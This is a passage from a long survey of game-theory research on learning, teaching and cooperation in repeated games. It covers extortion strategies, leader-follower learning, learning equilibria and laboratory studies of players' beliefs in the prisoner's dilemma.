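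*Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) added mistakes, which give mutants a safe moment to signal. *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (Maskin, 2009) explains the argument with a population in which partners cooperate and defect in alternate rounds, and defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. With the payoffs used here, they average 1.5 per round. A mutant would get at most 1 per round after breaking the pattern, so without mistakes the population is safe from such mutants.

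When players make mistakes, the pattern eventually breaks anyway. A mutant can then cooperate once as a signal, continue if the partner does the same, and otherwise defect forever. The mutant loses 1 point by signaling to an ordinary member of the population, but two mutants who meet each get 2 points per round from then on instead of 1, so patient mutants spread. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that when mistakes are rare and players are patient, any policy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that can resist such invasions must be almost fully cooperative.

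The argument fails in games where the punishment is efficient. In Maskin's example, both players get 2 per round until one deviates, after which the deviator gets 1 and the other gets 4. The original outcome is inefficient because the payoffs add up to 4, compared with 5 after a deviation. But a mutant can't invade, because the player who gets 4 after a deviation wouldn't want to change anything.

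Norman's players keep making mistakes, so one cooperative move is not reliable evidence of a change in policy. Suppose a player thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the other has begun to cooperate, and mistakes happen 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one cooperative move raises that chance to only 9%. A second raises it to 91%, and a third to 99.9%. Norman's players therefore begin with a limited experiment and become more tolerant as the other reciprocates.

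### Making dissatisfied players experiment

In *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games*, Jindani (2022) found a rule that selects efficient equilibria without assuming conservatism. Two players test their hypotheses much as before, but a player sometimes discards a hypothesis that has passed its test. This happens with probability ε raised to the power f(v), where ε is small, v is the player's average payoff in the sample, and f is increasing. Players with low payoffs therefore experiment more often, which Jindani notes is consistent with laboratory evidence.

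In the usual prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.01 and f(v) = v, a player in permanent defection gets 1 per round and discards a good hypothesis after one test in 100. The exploited player in the lopsided cycle gets 4/3 and does so after about one test in 460. With equal cooperation, each player gets 2 and does so after one test in 10,000. As ε shrinks, the ratios between these rates grow without limit, and the players spend almost all their time near equal cooperation. Grim trigger doesn't last either, since mistakes soon bring its payoffs close to those of permanent defection.

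Jindani proved that play is nearly always close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose payoffs are efficient and give f the same value for both players. In a 2024 talk on the paper, Jindani gave an asymmetric example in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 as the row player or 3 as the column player, and the cooperator gets −1.

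If both players judge their payoffs directly, the rule selects 2 for each, the efficient outcome that is best for the worse-off player. If each judges its payoff as a share of the most it could get without pushing the other below 0, the rule selects 2.4 for the row player and 1.6 for the column player. Both then get 60% of their maximum, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory. They could reach this division if the row player exploited the column player in two of every fifteen rounds.

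The theorem requires an efficient outcome that satisfies both players equally, and some games have none. In one coordination game, the only efficient outcome pays 2 to one player and 1 to the other. If both players judge their payoffs directly, Jindani can guarantee each at least about 1, but cannot establish what they believe or do off the path of play.

### Waiting times

These theorems describe shares of time in the very long run, and random search can be slow. Suppose a player draws hypotheses uniformly and needs each predicted probability to be within 0.05 of a policy that never randomizes. With a one-round memory, which involves four probabilities, one draw in 160,000 succeeds. A two-round memory involves sixteen, and the chance falls below one in 10²⁰. Players can speed up the search by favoring hypotheses that fit their data, as Jindani's rule allows, but while both defect, they learn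 little about how the other would respond to cooperation.

Conservatism makes good equilibria last longer, but it also slows the search for them. If each revision can move only 1% of a player's belief towards win-stay, lose-shift, going from near-certain distrust to near-certain trust takes about a hundred revisions. Norman's proof allows up to about 200 tests for the two players combined, which is 200,000 rounds if each test uses a sample of 1,000 rounds.

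The proof also requires each test in the sequence to start in one exact round. That requirement alone puts the guaranteed chance of the sequence below one in 10⁶⁰⁰. Players may escape by many quicker routes, but the theorem does not show how much quicker. The proof also gives large changes of hypothesis a much smaller probability, roughly the cube of this guaranteed chance. This is hard to believe of a real learner, who has good reason to consider very different hypotheses after one fails badly.

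The waiting times also fit poorly with discounting. At δ = 0.99, all rounds after the first thousand carry about 0.004% of the total weight, so a player would hardly care what happened after one test. Norman avoids this problem by choosing the sample size first and then assuming players are patient enough for it. Jindani fixes the players' patience first and the sample size last, so a single test may last longer than all the rounds that matter to them.

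### More players, and players who change the rule

Foster and Young's theorem covers any number of players, but Norman's and Jindani's cover only two. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, extended the idea of payoff-driven experiments to any number of players. If everyone experiments according to the same function, play is near the equilibria that are best for the worst-off player most of the time. In a stag hunt, for example, two players get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, so the rule selects the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag.

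However, the extension gives up reactive hypotheses. Yang and Wu's players assume that the others choose each action with a fixed probability, so the rule can select only among equilibria of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

Yang and Wu also show that a player can profit from being harder to satisfy. In one of their games, two players want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Each gets 2 if they go together to his or her favorite event, 1 if they go together to the other, and 0 if they split up. If both experiment the same way, they spend most of their time together at one event or the other, and the rule favors neither. If the football fan experiments as though every payoff were 0.1 lower, they nearly always end up at the football. The opera fan could respond by becoming even harder to satisfy, so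 the players have an incentive to change the learning rules that produced the efficient outcome.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, addressed both this problem and the waiting times by requiring the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium. A player who departs from the prescribed algorithm must lose by doing so within polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that if players can see each other's actions, such algorithms exist and can maximize the players' total payoff. If players see each other's actions imperfectly, such an equilibrium may not exist. Even with perfect observation, the guarantee applies only if everyone starts with the prescribed algorithm, whereas Foster and Young's players can start with any hypotheses.

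## Teaching a learner: leaders, extortion and commitment (2001–2022)

Most learning rules fail Brafman and Tennenholtz's test, because a player who knows how the other learns can choose actions to influence what the other learns. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates the problem with a small game.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
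|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row plays Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player 1 more than Up in either column. A row player who learns this will settle on Down, the column player will respond with Left, and they will get 2 and 1. If the row player keeps playing Up instead, an attentive column player will switch to Right, and they will get 3 and 2.

Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching are inseparable in a repeated game. An action that helps with one can hurt the other. For example, the earlier players who opened by defecting to find out whether they faced tit-for-tat also taught their opponents that they were defectors.

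A common standard for learning rules does not account for this. A rule has "no regret" if, in the long run, it earns at least as much as any single action would have earned against the moves the other player actually made. A player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player gets 2 per round. Constant defection would have earned 3 against the same cooperative moves, but in actual play it would have earned about 1, because the other player would have retaliated. Shoham and colleagues point out that a no-regret rule must therefore always defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

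### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2002), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested what a player can get from an opponent that only learns. Their learners used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value and usually picks the highest. One version had no memory, and the other remembered its own last action. Both acted at random in a tenth of the rounds to keep exploring.

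They matched these followers with two "leader" policies.

- **Bully** plays one action in every round, the one that pays best once the follower has adapted to it. It goes straight in chicken and defects in the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Godfather** picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs. It plays its half of the pair as long as the follower played the other half in the previous round, and otherwise holds the follower to its minimax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is tit-for-tat.

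In both games, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each 1. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 3.5 and 1.5 in chicken. The table shows the leaders' average payoffs over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds.

| Leader and game | Follower without memory | Follower with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bully, prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 |
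| Godfather, prisoner's dilemma | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| Bully, chicken | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Godfather, chicken | 2.85 | 2.95 |

Bully does almost as well as possible in chicken. The follower learns to swerve and goes straight only when it explores, in about 5% of rounds, so Bully averages 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 3.38.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather needs a follower that can connect a punishment with its own previous move. The follower without memory can't do this, so it mostly defects. But memory alone isn't enough for cooperation. Two followers with memory averaged only 1.20 against each other, because neither made a threat the other could learn from.

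Littman and Stone add that a player may gain by convincing a leader that it is too unsophisticated to be worth threatening. This protects the player from Godfather but not from Bully, which works as long as the opponent notices which action gives it a higher payoff.

Carrying out a threat can also hurt the player who made it. In chicken, Godfather punishes by going straight, which causes a crash if the other driver does the same. Cooper, Lee and colleagues therefore looked for punishments that are severe enough to deter the other player but lower the punisher's own payoff as little as possible.

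### Extortion

A leader can also demand more than an equal share. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that some policies based only on the last round fix the relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does.

A player's surplus is the amount by which its payoff exceeds 1. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, the following policy keeps the extortioner's average surplus at three times the victim's.

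| Last round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates now | Change from its last move | Its surplus last round minus three times the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 | −0.7 | −7 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 0.5 | +0.5 | +5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, the extortioner's last move counts as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. Over a long game, the changes in this column must average zero, because otherwise the probability of cooperating would eventually rise above 1 or fall below 0. Each number in the last column is ten times the one beside it, so the last column averages zero too. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times the victim's. Press and Dyson reached this result with determinants, and call such policies "zero-determinant" strategies.

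The victim's best reply is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in a share x of rounds, where x = 0.8x + 0.5(1 − x), so x = 5/7. The victim averages 2 × 5/7 = 10/7, or about 1.43, and the extortioner averages 2 × 5/7 + 3 × 2/7 = 16/7, or about 2.29. Their surpluses are 3/7 and 9/7, which is the intended ratio of 1 to 3. The victim can't do better because this outcome is Pareto-efficient, so any further gain would have to come at the extortioner's expense, and the fixed ratio rules that out.

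These payoffs are close to those of the lopsided cycle described earlier, 4/3 and 7/3. In that cycle, one departure leads to permanent defection, so the victim has to know the policy in advance. An extortioner's victim can instead find the best reply by trial and error. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner who demanded five times the victim's surplus, against victims who repeatedly made small changes that raised their own payoffs. In all ten runs they show, the victim ended up giving the extortioner the highest payoff the policy allows.

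Greedier policies bring diminishing returns. If the extortioner demands a surplus ten times the victim's, it gets at most 2.43 and the victim 1.14. As this ratio grows, the payoffs approach 5/2 and 1, the same limits as when a player commits to exploiting a very patient opponent. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a ratio of one.

A related policy fixes the other player's average payoff, whatever the other player does. A player who cooperates with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 after the four outcomes in the table gives the other exactly 1.5 per round on average. A player who switched slowly between such policies could reward almost any behavior it wanted to teach.

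Press and Dyson's results concern average payoffs over an endless game. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) write in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that the theory is still incomplete for players who discount the future or have long memories. In this example, discounting makes little difference. At δ = 0.9, the extortioner can enforce the same ratio of three between discounted surpluses by opening with a defection and dividing each probability in the table by 0.9. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner again gets 16/7 and the opponent 10/7. The extortioner can enforce this ratio whenever δ is at least 5/7.

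### When the victim can refuse

Cooperating is the victim's best reply only if the extortioner's policy is fixed. A victim who thinks the extortioner might change it can refuse to cooperate. If the victim always defects, both players end up with 1 per round, so the victim loses 3/7 and the extortioner loses 9/7 compared with what they would get if the victim cooperated. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is futile if the extortioner has "gone to lunch" and left its policy running.

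The outcome thus depends on which player adapts. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. But people often give in to extortion when they know they are playing a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports experiments in which extortionate programs did better than generous ones if the games were long and people knew this. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

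### Why a player would rather teach than learn

In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2015; final version 2022) asked whether anyone would choose to be the learner. He considered "uncoupled" learning rules, which can use a player's own payoffs and everyone's past actions, but not the other players' payoffs. Some of these rules lead to a one-shot Nash equilibrium in every game if all players follow them.

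Schipper's counterexample uses two games that differ only in what Rowena, the row player, gets from Bottom. The column player is Colin.

| | Colin plays Left | Colin plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena plays Top (both games)** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena plays Bottom (game 1)** | 17, 7 | 14, 6 |
| **Rowena plays Bottom (game 2)** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

1. In game 1, Bottom is always better for Rowena, and Colin's best reply to it is Left. If both follow rules that find the equilibrium, they end up there, with 17 and 7.
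2. In game 2, Top is always better for Rowena, and Colin's best reply is Right. The same rules lead to 13 for each.
3. Colin's payoffs are the same in both games, so his rule can tell them apart only by what Rowena does.
4. In game 2, Rowena can therefore behave exactly as her rule would in game 1. Colin learns to play Left, and she gets 15 instead of 13, while his payoff falls from 13 to 7.

Rowena therefore has no reason to follow the rule in game 2 if Colin follows his. Schipper concludes that no uncoupled rule can both lead to equilibrium in every game and be a best response when the other player uses such a rule. Here players choose one rule for all games and judge it by its average payoff. Small changes in the payoffs don't affect the argument, so games like this one are common enough to matter for the average.

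The same trick works for whatever action a player would most like to commit to. There is always some game in which that action is dominant for her and her opponent's payoffs are unchanged. By acting as if she were in that game, she can secure the payoff from committing to the action. In chicken, for example, she drives as if going straight were always best. Schipper proved that, averaged over all two-player games with a pure equilibrium, teaching an uncoupled learner earns at least the commitment payoff and strictly more than learning does. The learner's ignorance of the teacher's payoffs plays the same role as the small doubt in Levine and Fudenberg's reputation model.

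Two classes of games are notable exceptions. The first consists of games that both players can solve just by avoiding dominated actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who always cooperates teaches such a learner only to defect. The second consists of the common-interest games that Aumann and Sorin studied, where teaching can't improve on the best equilibrium. In each class, some learning rule finds an equilibrium and gives neither player a reason to abandon the rule, but only if the players know they will never face a game outside the class.

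The theorem is about rules that lead to equilibria of the one-shot game, so it doesn't apply directly to patient players who can reach other equilibria of the repeated game. Schipper argues that it still restricts them. Patient Bayesian learners like those of Kalai and Lehrer can't settle on the one-shot equilibrium in both of Rowena's games, because she would gain by pretending in the second.

A teacher can sometimes earn even more than the commitment payoff by exploiting the learner's delayed response. Schipper describes an experiment in which people competed with a computer that always chose the best reply to their previous output. The price was 109 minus the two sellers' total output, or zero if that was negative, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In equilibrium, each seller would make 36 units and earn a profit of 1,296. A seller who committed to making 54 units would earn 1,458. One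 participant beat this by cycling through four quantities. For example, a seller who repeatedly makes 108, 68, 54 and then 41 units averages 1,522. Making 108 units loses money, but the computer responds by producing nothing in the next round, and the seller profits while the computer's output recovers.

### When both players teach

In chicken, these incentives create a new problem because each driver wants the other to be the learner. With the payoffs used earlier, a Bully gets 3 against a learner, who gets 1. Two Bullies crash in every round and get 0. Two simple learners tend to settle by chance on one of the two equilibria, so each can expect 2 on average.

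| | Column learns | Column uses Bully |
|---|---|---|
| **Row learns** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row uses Bully** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Littman and Stone describe this as a "meta-game of chicken", in which each player puts off learning for as long as possible, just as players in the original game put off swerving.

Godfather is safer in one respect, because two players who use it both swerve and get 2. But when Godfather meets Bully, it punishes by going straight, and the two crash from the second round on. The equilibrium between two Godfathers is also fragile, because either could become an ordinary learner and still average 2, and the other would then do better by switching to Bully.

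Extortion has a similar weakness. If two extortioners each enforce a surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, and the players end up in mutual defection. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026), later research found that extortionate strategies don't dominate evolving populations.

If neither driver is irrevocably committed, the result may be the war of attrition mentioned earlier. Atakan and Ekmekci cite a 2000 result by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showing that bargaining takes this form when each side may be committed to its demand and offers follow each other quickly. A simple version in chicken shows how wasteful this can be. Suppose both drivers go straight until one gives in and swerves forever, and that both keep swerving if they give in at the same time. If each gives in with probability q per round, giving in now is worth 1 + q per round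 on average. Holding out for one more round is worth 3q + δ(1 − q)(1 + q). The two are equal in a symmetric equilibrium, which gives q ≈ 0.051 at δ = 0.9.

The drivers then expect about nine crashes before the war ends, and each expects an average payoff of only 1.05. Giving in at the start would have guaranteed 1, so the fighting uses up nearly everything the winner might gain. If the drivers are more patient, the war lasts longer and the expected payoff falls even closer to 1.

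Littman and Stone suggested mixing leading and following according to how the opponent behaves. In *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games*, 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2005) built a learner that estimates how its actions change the other player's policy and accounts for this when updating its own. Two such agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Against another algorithm that could also learn to cooperate, the faster learner at first exploited the slower one. The same approach later led to neural agents that learn to extort (described in a later section).

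### Choosing the learning algorithms

*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) applies Brafman and Tennenholtz's idea to people or organizations that each choose a learning program to act for them. The choices are simultaneous, and each party receives its program's long-run average payoff. A learning equilibrium is a pair of programs, each a best response to the other. Two programs can reliably find an equilibrium of the underlying game without being best responses to each other, as Rowena's case shows.

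Clifton and Riché's construction works like the folk theorem, with learning algorithms in place of policies. The target is the outcome that maximizes a welfare function, which measures how good an outcome is for the players together, for example by summing their payoffs. The environment is unknown in advance, so the algorithms have to learn both how to reach the target and how to punish.

1. The players agree on a welfare function and on an algorithm for maximizing it.
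2. The programs divide the game into blocks. In each block, a program spends some time learning a policy and then uses it.
3. If the other program followed the agreed algorithm throughout the previous block, the program learns and uses the cooperative policy.
4. Otherwise, it learns and uses a policy that keeps the other's payoff low. It returns to cooperation after a block in which the other complies.

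Clifton and Riché proved that two such programs form a learning equilibrium if, among other conditions, punishment leaves each player worse off than cooperation and the share of time spent learning shrinks toward zero. The punishments are temporary, but each must last long enough for a program to learn how to punish effectively.

This approach avoids Schipper's impossibility result because the programs have access to each other's payoffs and can aim for outcomes that are not equilibria of the one-shot game. In both of Rowena and Colin's games, Top and Left give the highest total payoff, with 16 for Rowena and 12 for Colin. Rowena's 16 is more than the 15 she could get by pretending in game 2. In game 1 she could get 17 by switching to Bottom, but punishment would then hold her to 14.

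The proof assumes that each program can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. In a later version, *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché had each program infer this from the other's actions instead. Their "learning tit-for-tat" compares how well two models explain those actions. The first model assumes that the other program is learning to maximize the sum of payoffs, and the second allows any behavior. If the first fits clearly worse, the program punishes for 20 rounds.

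In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, each lowered by 3, two such programs learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulated the test, using its exact threshold, and defected whenever it predicted that it would escape detection. The exploiter ended up cooperating too, apparently because it came to predict punishment. These experiments show that the test can work against one kind of cheating, but they don't prove that the programs are in equilibrium when each observes only the other's actions.

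Like the folk theorem, the construction doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will choose. Agreeing on a welfare function may not settle this, because several outcomes can have equal welfare. In chicken, the payoffs add up to 4 for mutual swerving and for both one-sided outcomes, so maximizing the sum doesn't determine who should swerve. A rule that favors the worse-off player would select mutual swerving, but a driver who expects to win has a reason to prefer a different rule. The construction also assumes that the players choose their programs simultaneously. If one player visibly deploys Bully first, the other's best response is a learner that swerves.

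## What people believe about their partners in the laboratory

In theory, whether two patient players cooperate depends on what each believes about the other's policy. Economists can test this by asking people for their beliefs and paying them for accuracy. People who expect more cooperation cooperate more, but stated beliefs leave much of their behavior unexplained.

### Choosing a policy and guessing everyone else's

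In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2022) had 394 students play 25 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner and δ = 0.75. At the start of each game, each student picked one of ten policies, then watched it play against the partner's. The policies included constant cooperation, constant defection, coin flipping, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, and stricter, more lenient or initially defecting variants of the last two.

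Each player earned 25 points per round if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. A player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection should cooperate if the chance that the partner uses grim trigger is at least 81%, 27% or 16%, respectively. In the first game, 68% of students in the low-reward sessions picked a policy that opens with defection, compared with 30% in the high-reward sessions.

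In the first and last games, the students also estimated what share of the others had picked each policy. They gave these estimates after making their own choice, so that the question could not influence it. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) later used the same data to sort the students into groups with similar beliefs. The table combines these groups by each group's most representative belief.

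| Representative belief of the student's group | Students, first game | Students, last game |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal weight on all ten policies | 187 | 113 |
| At least half the weight on constant defection | 54 | 75 |
| At least half the weight on constant cooperation | 16 | 8 |
| Some other pattern | 137 | 198 |

Almost half of the students thus began with nearly equal weights. Gill and Rosokha interpret this as a belief that others choose at random, but the students may instead have had no idea and spread their guesses evenly. The best reply to equal weights is constant defection when the reward is low and a lenient form of grim trigger when it is high, so behavior can differ between games even if beliefs don't.

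In the first game, 25.4% of students picked the exact best reply to their stated beliefs, well above the roughly 10% that random choice would produce. Half picked a policy that earned within 3.15% of what the best reply earned, but the researchers set that margin so that exactly half would qualify, so this figure is not very informative by itself.

Beliefs accounted for 36% of the variation in cooperation in the first game and 23% in the last. However, payoff maximization can't explain all of this link. In the low-reward sessions, constant defection was within the 3.15% margin for 97% of students, while grim trigger was within it for only 13%. Yet about a third of the students in these sessions did not pick a policy that opens with defection. They may have wanted to reciprocate the cooperation they expected, or misjudged which policy would pay best.

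Some students may also have assumed that others think as they do and based their stated beliefs on their own choices. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 60% of students thought that at most a fifth of the others had picked the same policy as they had.

### How trusting people learn to cooperate

The students' beliefs responded to experience, but their initial beliefs still mattered after 24 games. Gill and Rosokha measured optimism as the rate at which a student expected others to cooperate with one another. Among students with similar experience and similar first choices, a 10-point difference in initial optimism was associated with a difference of about 4 points at the end.

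A questionnaire at the start of the experiment measured how much each student trusted other people. Trust did not predict beliefs or choices in the first game, but over the later games, students one standard deviation higher in trust cooperated about 2 percentage points more and ended up more optimistic.

The difference came from how they reacted to their partners. When a partner's policy was 10 points more cooperative than the median, students one standard deviation above average in trust cooperated about 0.7 points more in the next game, while those one standard deviation below average cooperated only 0.2 points more. When the partner's policy was 10 points less cooperative than the median, the trusting students cooperated 0.3 points less and the distrustful ones 1.4 points less. These effects are small, but Gill and Rosokha's simulations suggest they would accumulate if trusting people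 played only with one another.

Because the students committed to a policy for the whole game, they could not test a partner partway through or try to teach one.

### Recovering beliefs about policies from forecasts

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel 2022, not Nachbar's paper of the same title), 302 subjects chose an action in each round and then estimated the probability that their partner was cooperating in that round. Some played games of exactly eight rounds, and others played games that continued after each round with probability 7/8.

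On average, these forecasts were within three percentage points of actual behavior. Subjects also took the future into account. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in round 8 above 95% if the game might continue, but below 60% if they knew it was the last round.

The researchers inferred subjects' beliefs about whole policies from their forecasts. Suppose a subject considers only constant defection, constant cooperation and grim trigger, and expects the partner to cooperate in round 1 with probability 0.6. The subject must then believe that the partner is a constant defector with probability 0.4. Suppose the subject then defects in round 1, the partner cooperates, and the subject expects cooperation in round 2 with probability 0.1. Only a constant cooperator would cooperate again, so by Bayes' rule the original belief gave constant cooperation 0.1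 × 0.6 = 0.06 and grim trigger 0.54. If the subject had cooperated in round 1, a partner following either policy would have cooperated again, so the forecast could not have distinguished the two.

The researchers then grouped subjects by the policy that best fitted their play. The table shows four of the groups from late games of uncertain length. The rows for beliefs add up to less than 100% where subjects also gave weight to other policies.

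| Subject's own policy | Belief in grim trigger | Belief in tit-for-tat | Belief in constant cooperation | Belief in constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 28% | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Grim trigger | 80% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant cooperation | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Constant defection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| *Estimated actual shares* | *18%* | *36%* | *11%* | *9%* |

Most groups, including those using tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection, chose strategies close to the best reply to their own beliefs. The main exception was constant cooperators, who expected so much unconditional cooperation that they would have earned more by defecting. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that these players may care about the other player's payoff.

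These estimates are imprecise because most play stays on the path, where rival hypotheses predict the same actions. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are especially hard for both subjects and researchers to tell apart. The method assigned 59% of subjects to tit-for-tat, but a separate estimate of its share in the whole population was 36%. For the tit-for-tat group, the estimated beliefs in grim trigger and tit-for-tat each have a standard error of at least 13 percentage points.

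Forecasts were also least accurate in situations that rarely arose. The researchers divided the probability of cooperation into thirds (unlikely, uncertain and likely) and checked whether subjects' forecasts fell in the correct third. In the games of uncertain length, 80% of second-round forecasts did. After a subject had cooperated and the partner had defected, only 29% did, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

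Aoyagi and colleagues argue that different beliefs persist because people seldom see the histories that would correct them. Self-confirming equilibrium allows this kind of lasting ignorance about how others would react to untried actions. The argument explains confusion between grim trigger and tit-for-tat better than it explains the constant defectors' beliefs, because about 80% of subjects cooperated in round 1 and constant defectors could see this. The estimate that these defectors expected everyone else to defect may partly reflect how few of them there were, or they may have failed to learn from what they saw.

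In the eight-round games, small errors in beliefs helped keep cooperation going. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects overestimated the chance that their partner would cooperate in round 7 by 13 percentage points. Given what others actually did, about 80% of subjects would have earned more by cooperating less, although most played close to the best reply to their own beliefs.

### A model that learns only the first move

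A model can predict cooperation well without including players' beliefs. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used data from 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants. In their six-parameter model, experience changes only a player's first move in each game.

After the first round, everyone in the model follows the same fixed rule. Players cooperate with probability 99.5% after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after exactly one of them cooperated, and 1.2% after mutual defection.

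In the model, players' initial chance of opening with cooperation depends on the payoffs and δ, and is higher the further δ lies above the threshold at which grim trigger beats constant defection in Dal Bó and Fréchette's two-policy comparison. Players then learn from each game. They become more likely to repeat their first move if their total payoff was higher than mutual defection would have given them, and less likely if it was lower.

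With the payoffs used in earlier examples and δ = 0.9, the model gives a new player a 51% chance of opening with cooperation. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation raise that chance to 86%. If the player instead defects against a cooperator in round 1 and both defect from then on, the chance falls to 42%.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used models fitted to other sessions to predict the average cooperation rate in each session from only its payoffs, its δ, and the number and lengths of its games. In a harder test, they fitted the models only to games in which cooperation was clearly more or less attractive than in the game they were predicting. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

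| Method | Error for new sessions (percentage points) | Error for different kinds of game |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Learn beliefs about tit-for-tat and constant defection | 13.8 | – |
| Regression on how favorable the game is to cooperation | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Learn which whole policy pays best | 13.2 | – |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 |
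| Learn only the first move | 11.7 | 13.3 |

The model is significantly better than the two rivals that learn about whole policies, but its lead over the best machine-learning method is not statistically significant in either column. Letting players also learn how to act in later rounds did not improve the predictions. People might not bother with this extra learning because it adds little to their earnings. In the researchers' simulations, a player who never learned earned 43.6 per session, one who learned only the first move earned 54.3, and one who learned every move earned 55.4.

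Beliefs may still matter despite this success. In the competing belief-learning model, players considered only two policies and learned only from partners' first moves. Gill and Rosokha found that a good experience with cooperation can also make people more optimistic, and both kinds of learning then lead to more cooperation.

The two differ more clearly for a player who defects against a cooperator. Such a player has reason to be more optimistic about partners, but has also just profited from defecting. In Gill and Rosokha's data, students whose policy opened with defection were slightly more likely to choose such a policy again after meeting a more cooperative partner. This result fits the first-move model, but a player who has learned that partners tolerate defection also has reason to keep exploiting them.

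The model also implies that chance can have lasting effects. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 people playing 10,000 games each. In one game moderately favorable to cooperation, the middle 90% of groups ended with cooperation rates from 0% to 79%, although everyone followed the same learning rule. With groups of 100, the range was 15% to 64%.

### Playing against a known policy

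Experimenters can remove uncertainty about a partner by replacing the partner with a computer and announcing its policy. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told subjects they were playing against grim trigger. The best reply is to cooperate in every round if δ is high enough and to defect in every round otherwise. Only 1–3% of subjects always behaved as the theory predicts, and 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time.

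An earlier version of the paper from 2021 describes typical mistakes. Some subjects cooperated and then defected, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon. Others defected and then tried cooperating again, which is useless against grim trigger. Duffy and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a measure of cognition made the second mistake less often. Subjects also responded to incentives, cooperating more in the first round when the game was more likely to continue.

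These failures are compatible with the nearly best replies in the other experiments, because the tasks differed. Gill and Rosokha's students chose from a short list of complete policies, and a choice could count as good without being exactly right. Duffy and colleagues' subjects had to work out the right action again in every round, and their behavior suggests that correcting people's beliefs about a partner would not be enough to make them play optimally.

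People who know only that they are playing against a machine still have to guess its policy. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) matched people online with algorithms that either imitated humans or maximized profit. How much people cooperated depended on the type of algorithm, and the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their behavior better when the algorithm maximized profit.

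In Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 126 people played with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 and chatted with it either before every round or only before the first round of each game. Cooperation was high, and at first it was similar to the level in an earlier experiment in which 108 people played with one another.

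## Following the hypothesis that promises the most (2018–2024)

Laboratory subjects learn what to expect by playing the same game with one partner after another. In 2018, the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that a player can gain similar experience just by thinking. A chess player who imagines moving a bishop, sees that this would lose the game, and leaves the bishop where it is has learned from an imagined game. Someone facing a prisoner's dilemma only once can also work out what both players would do if they had less time to think, and respond to that. Demski called the order of such imagined games "logical time".

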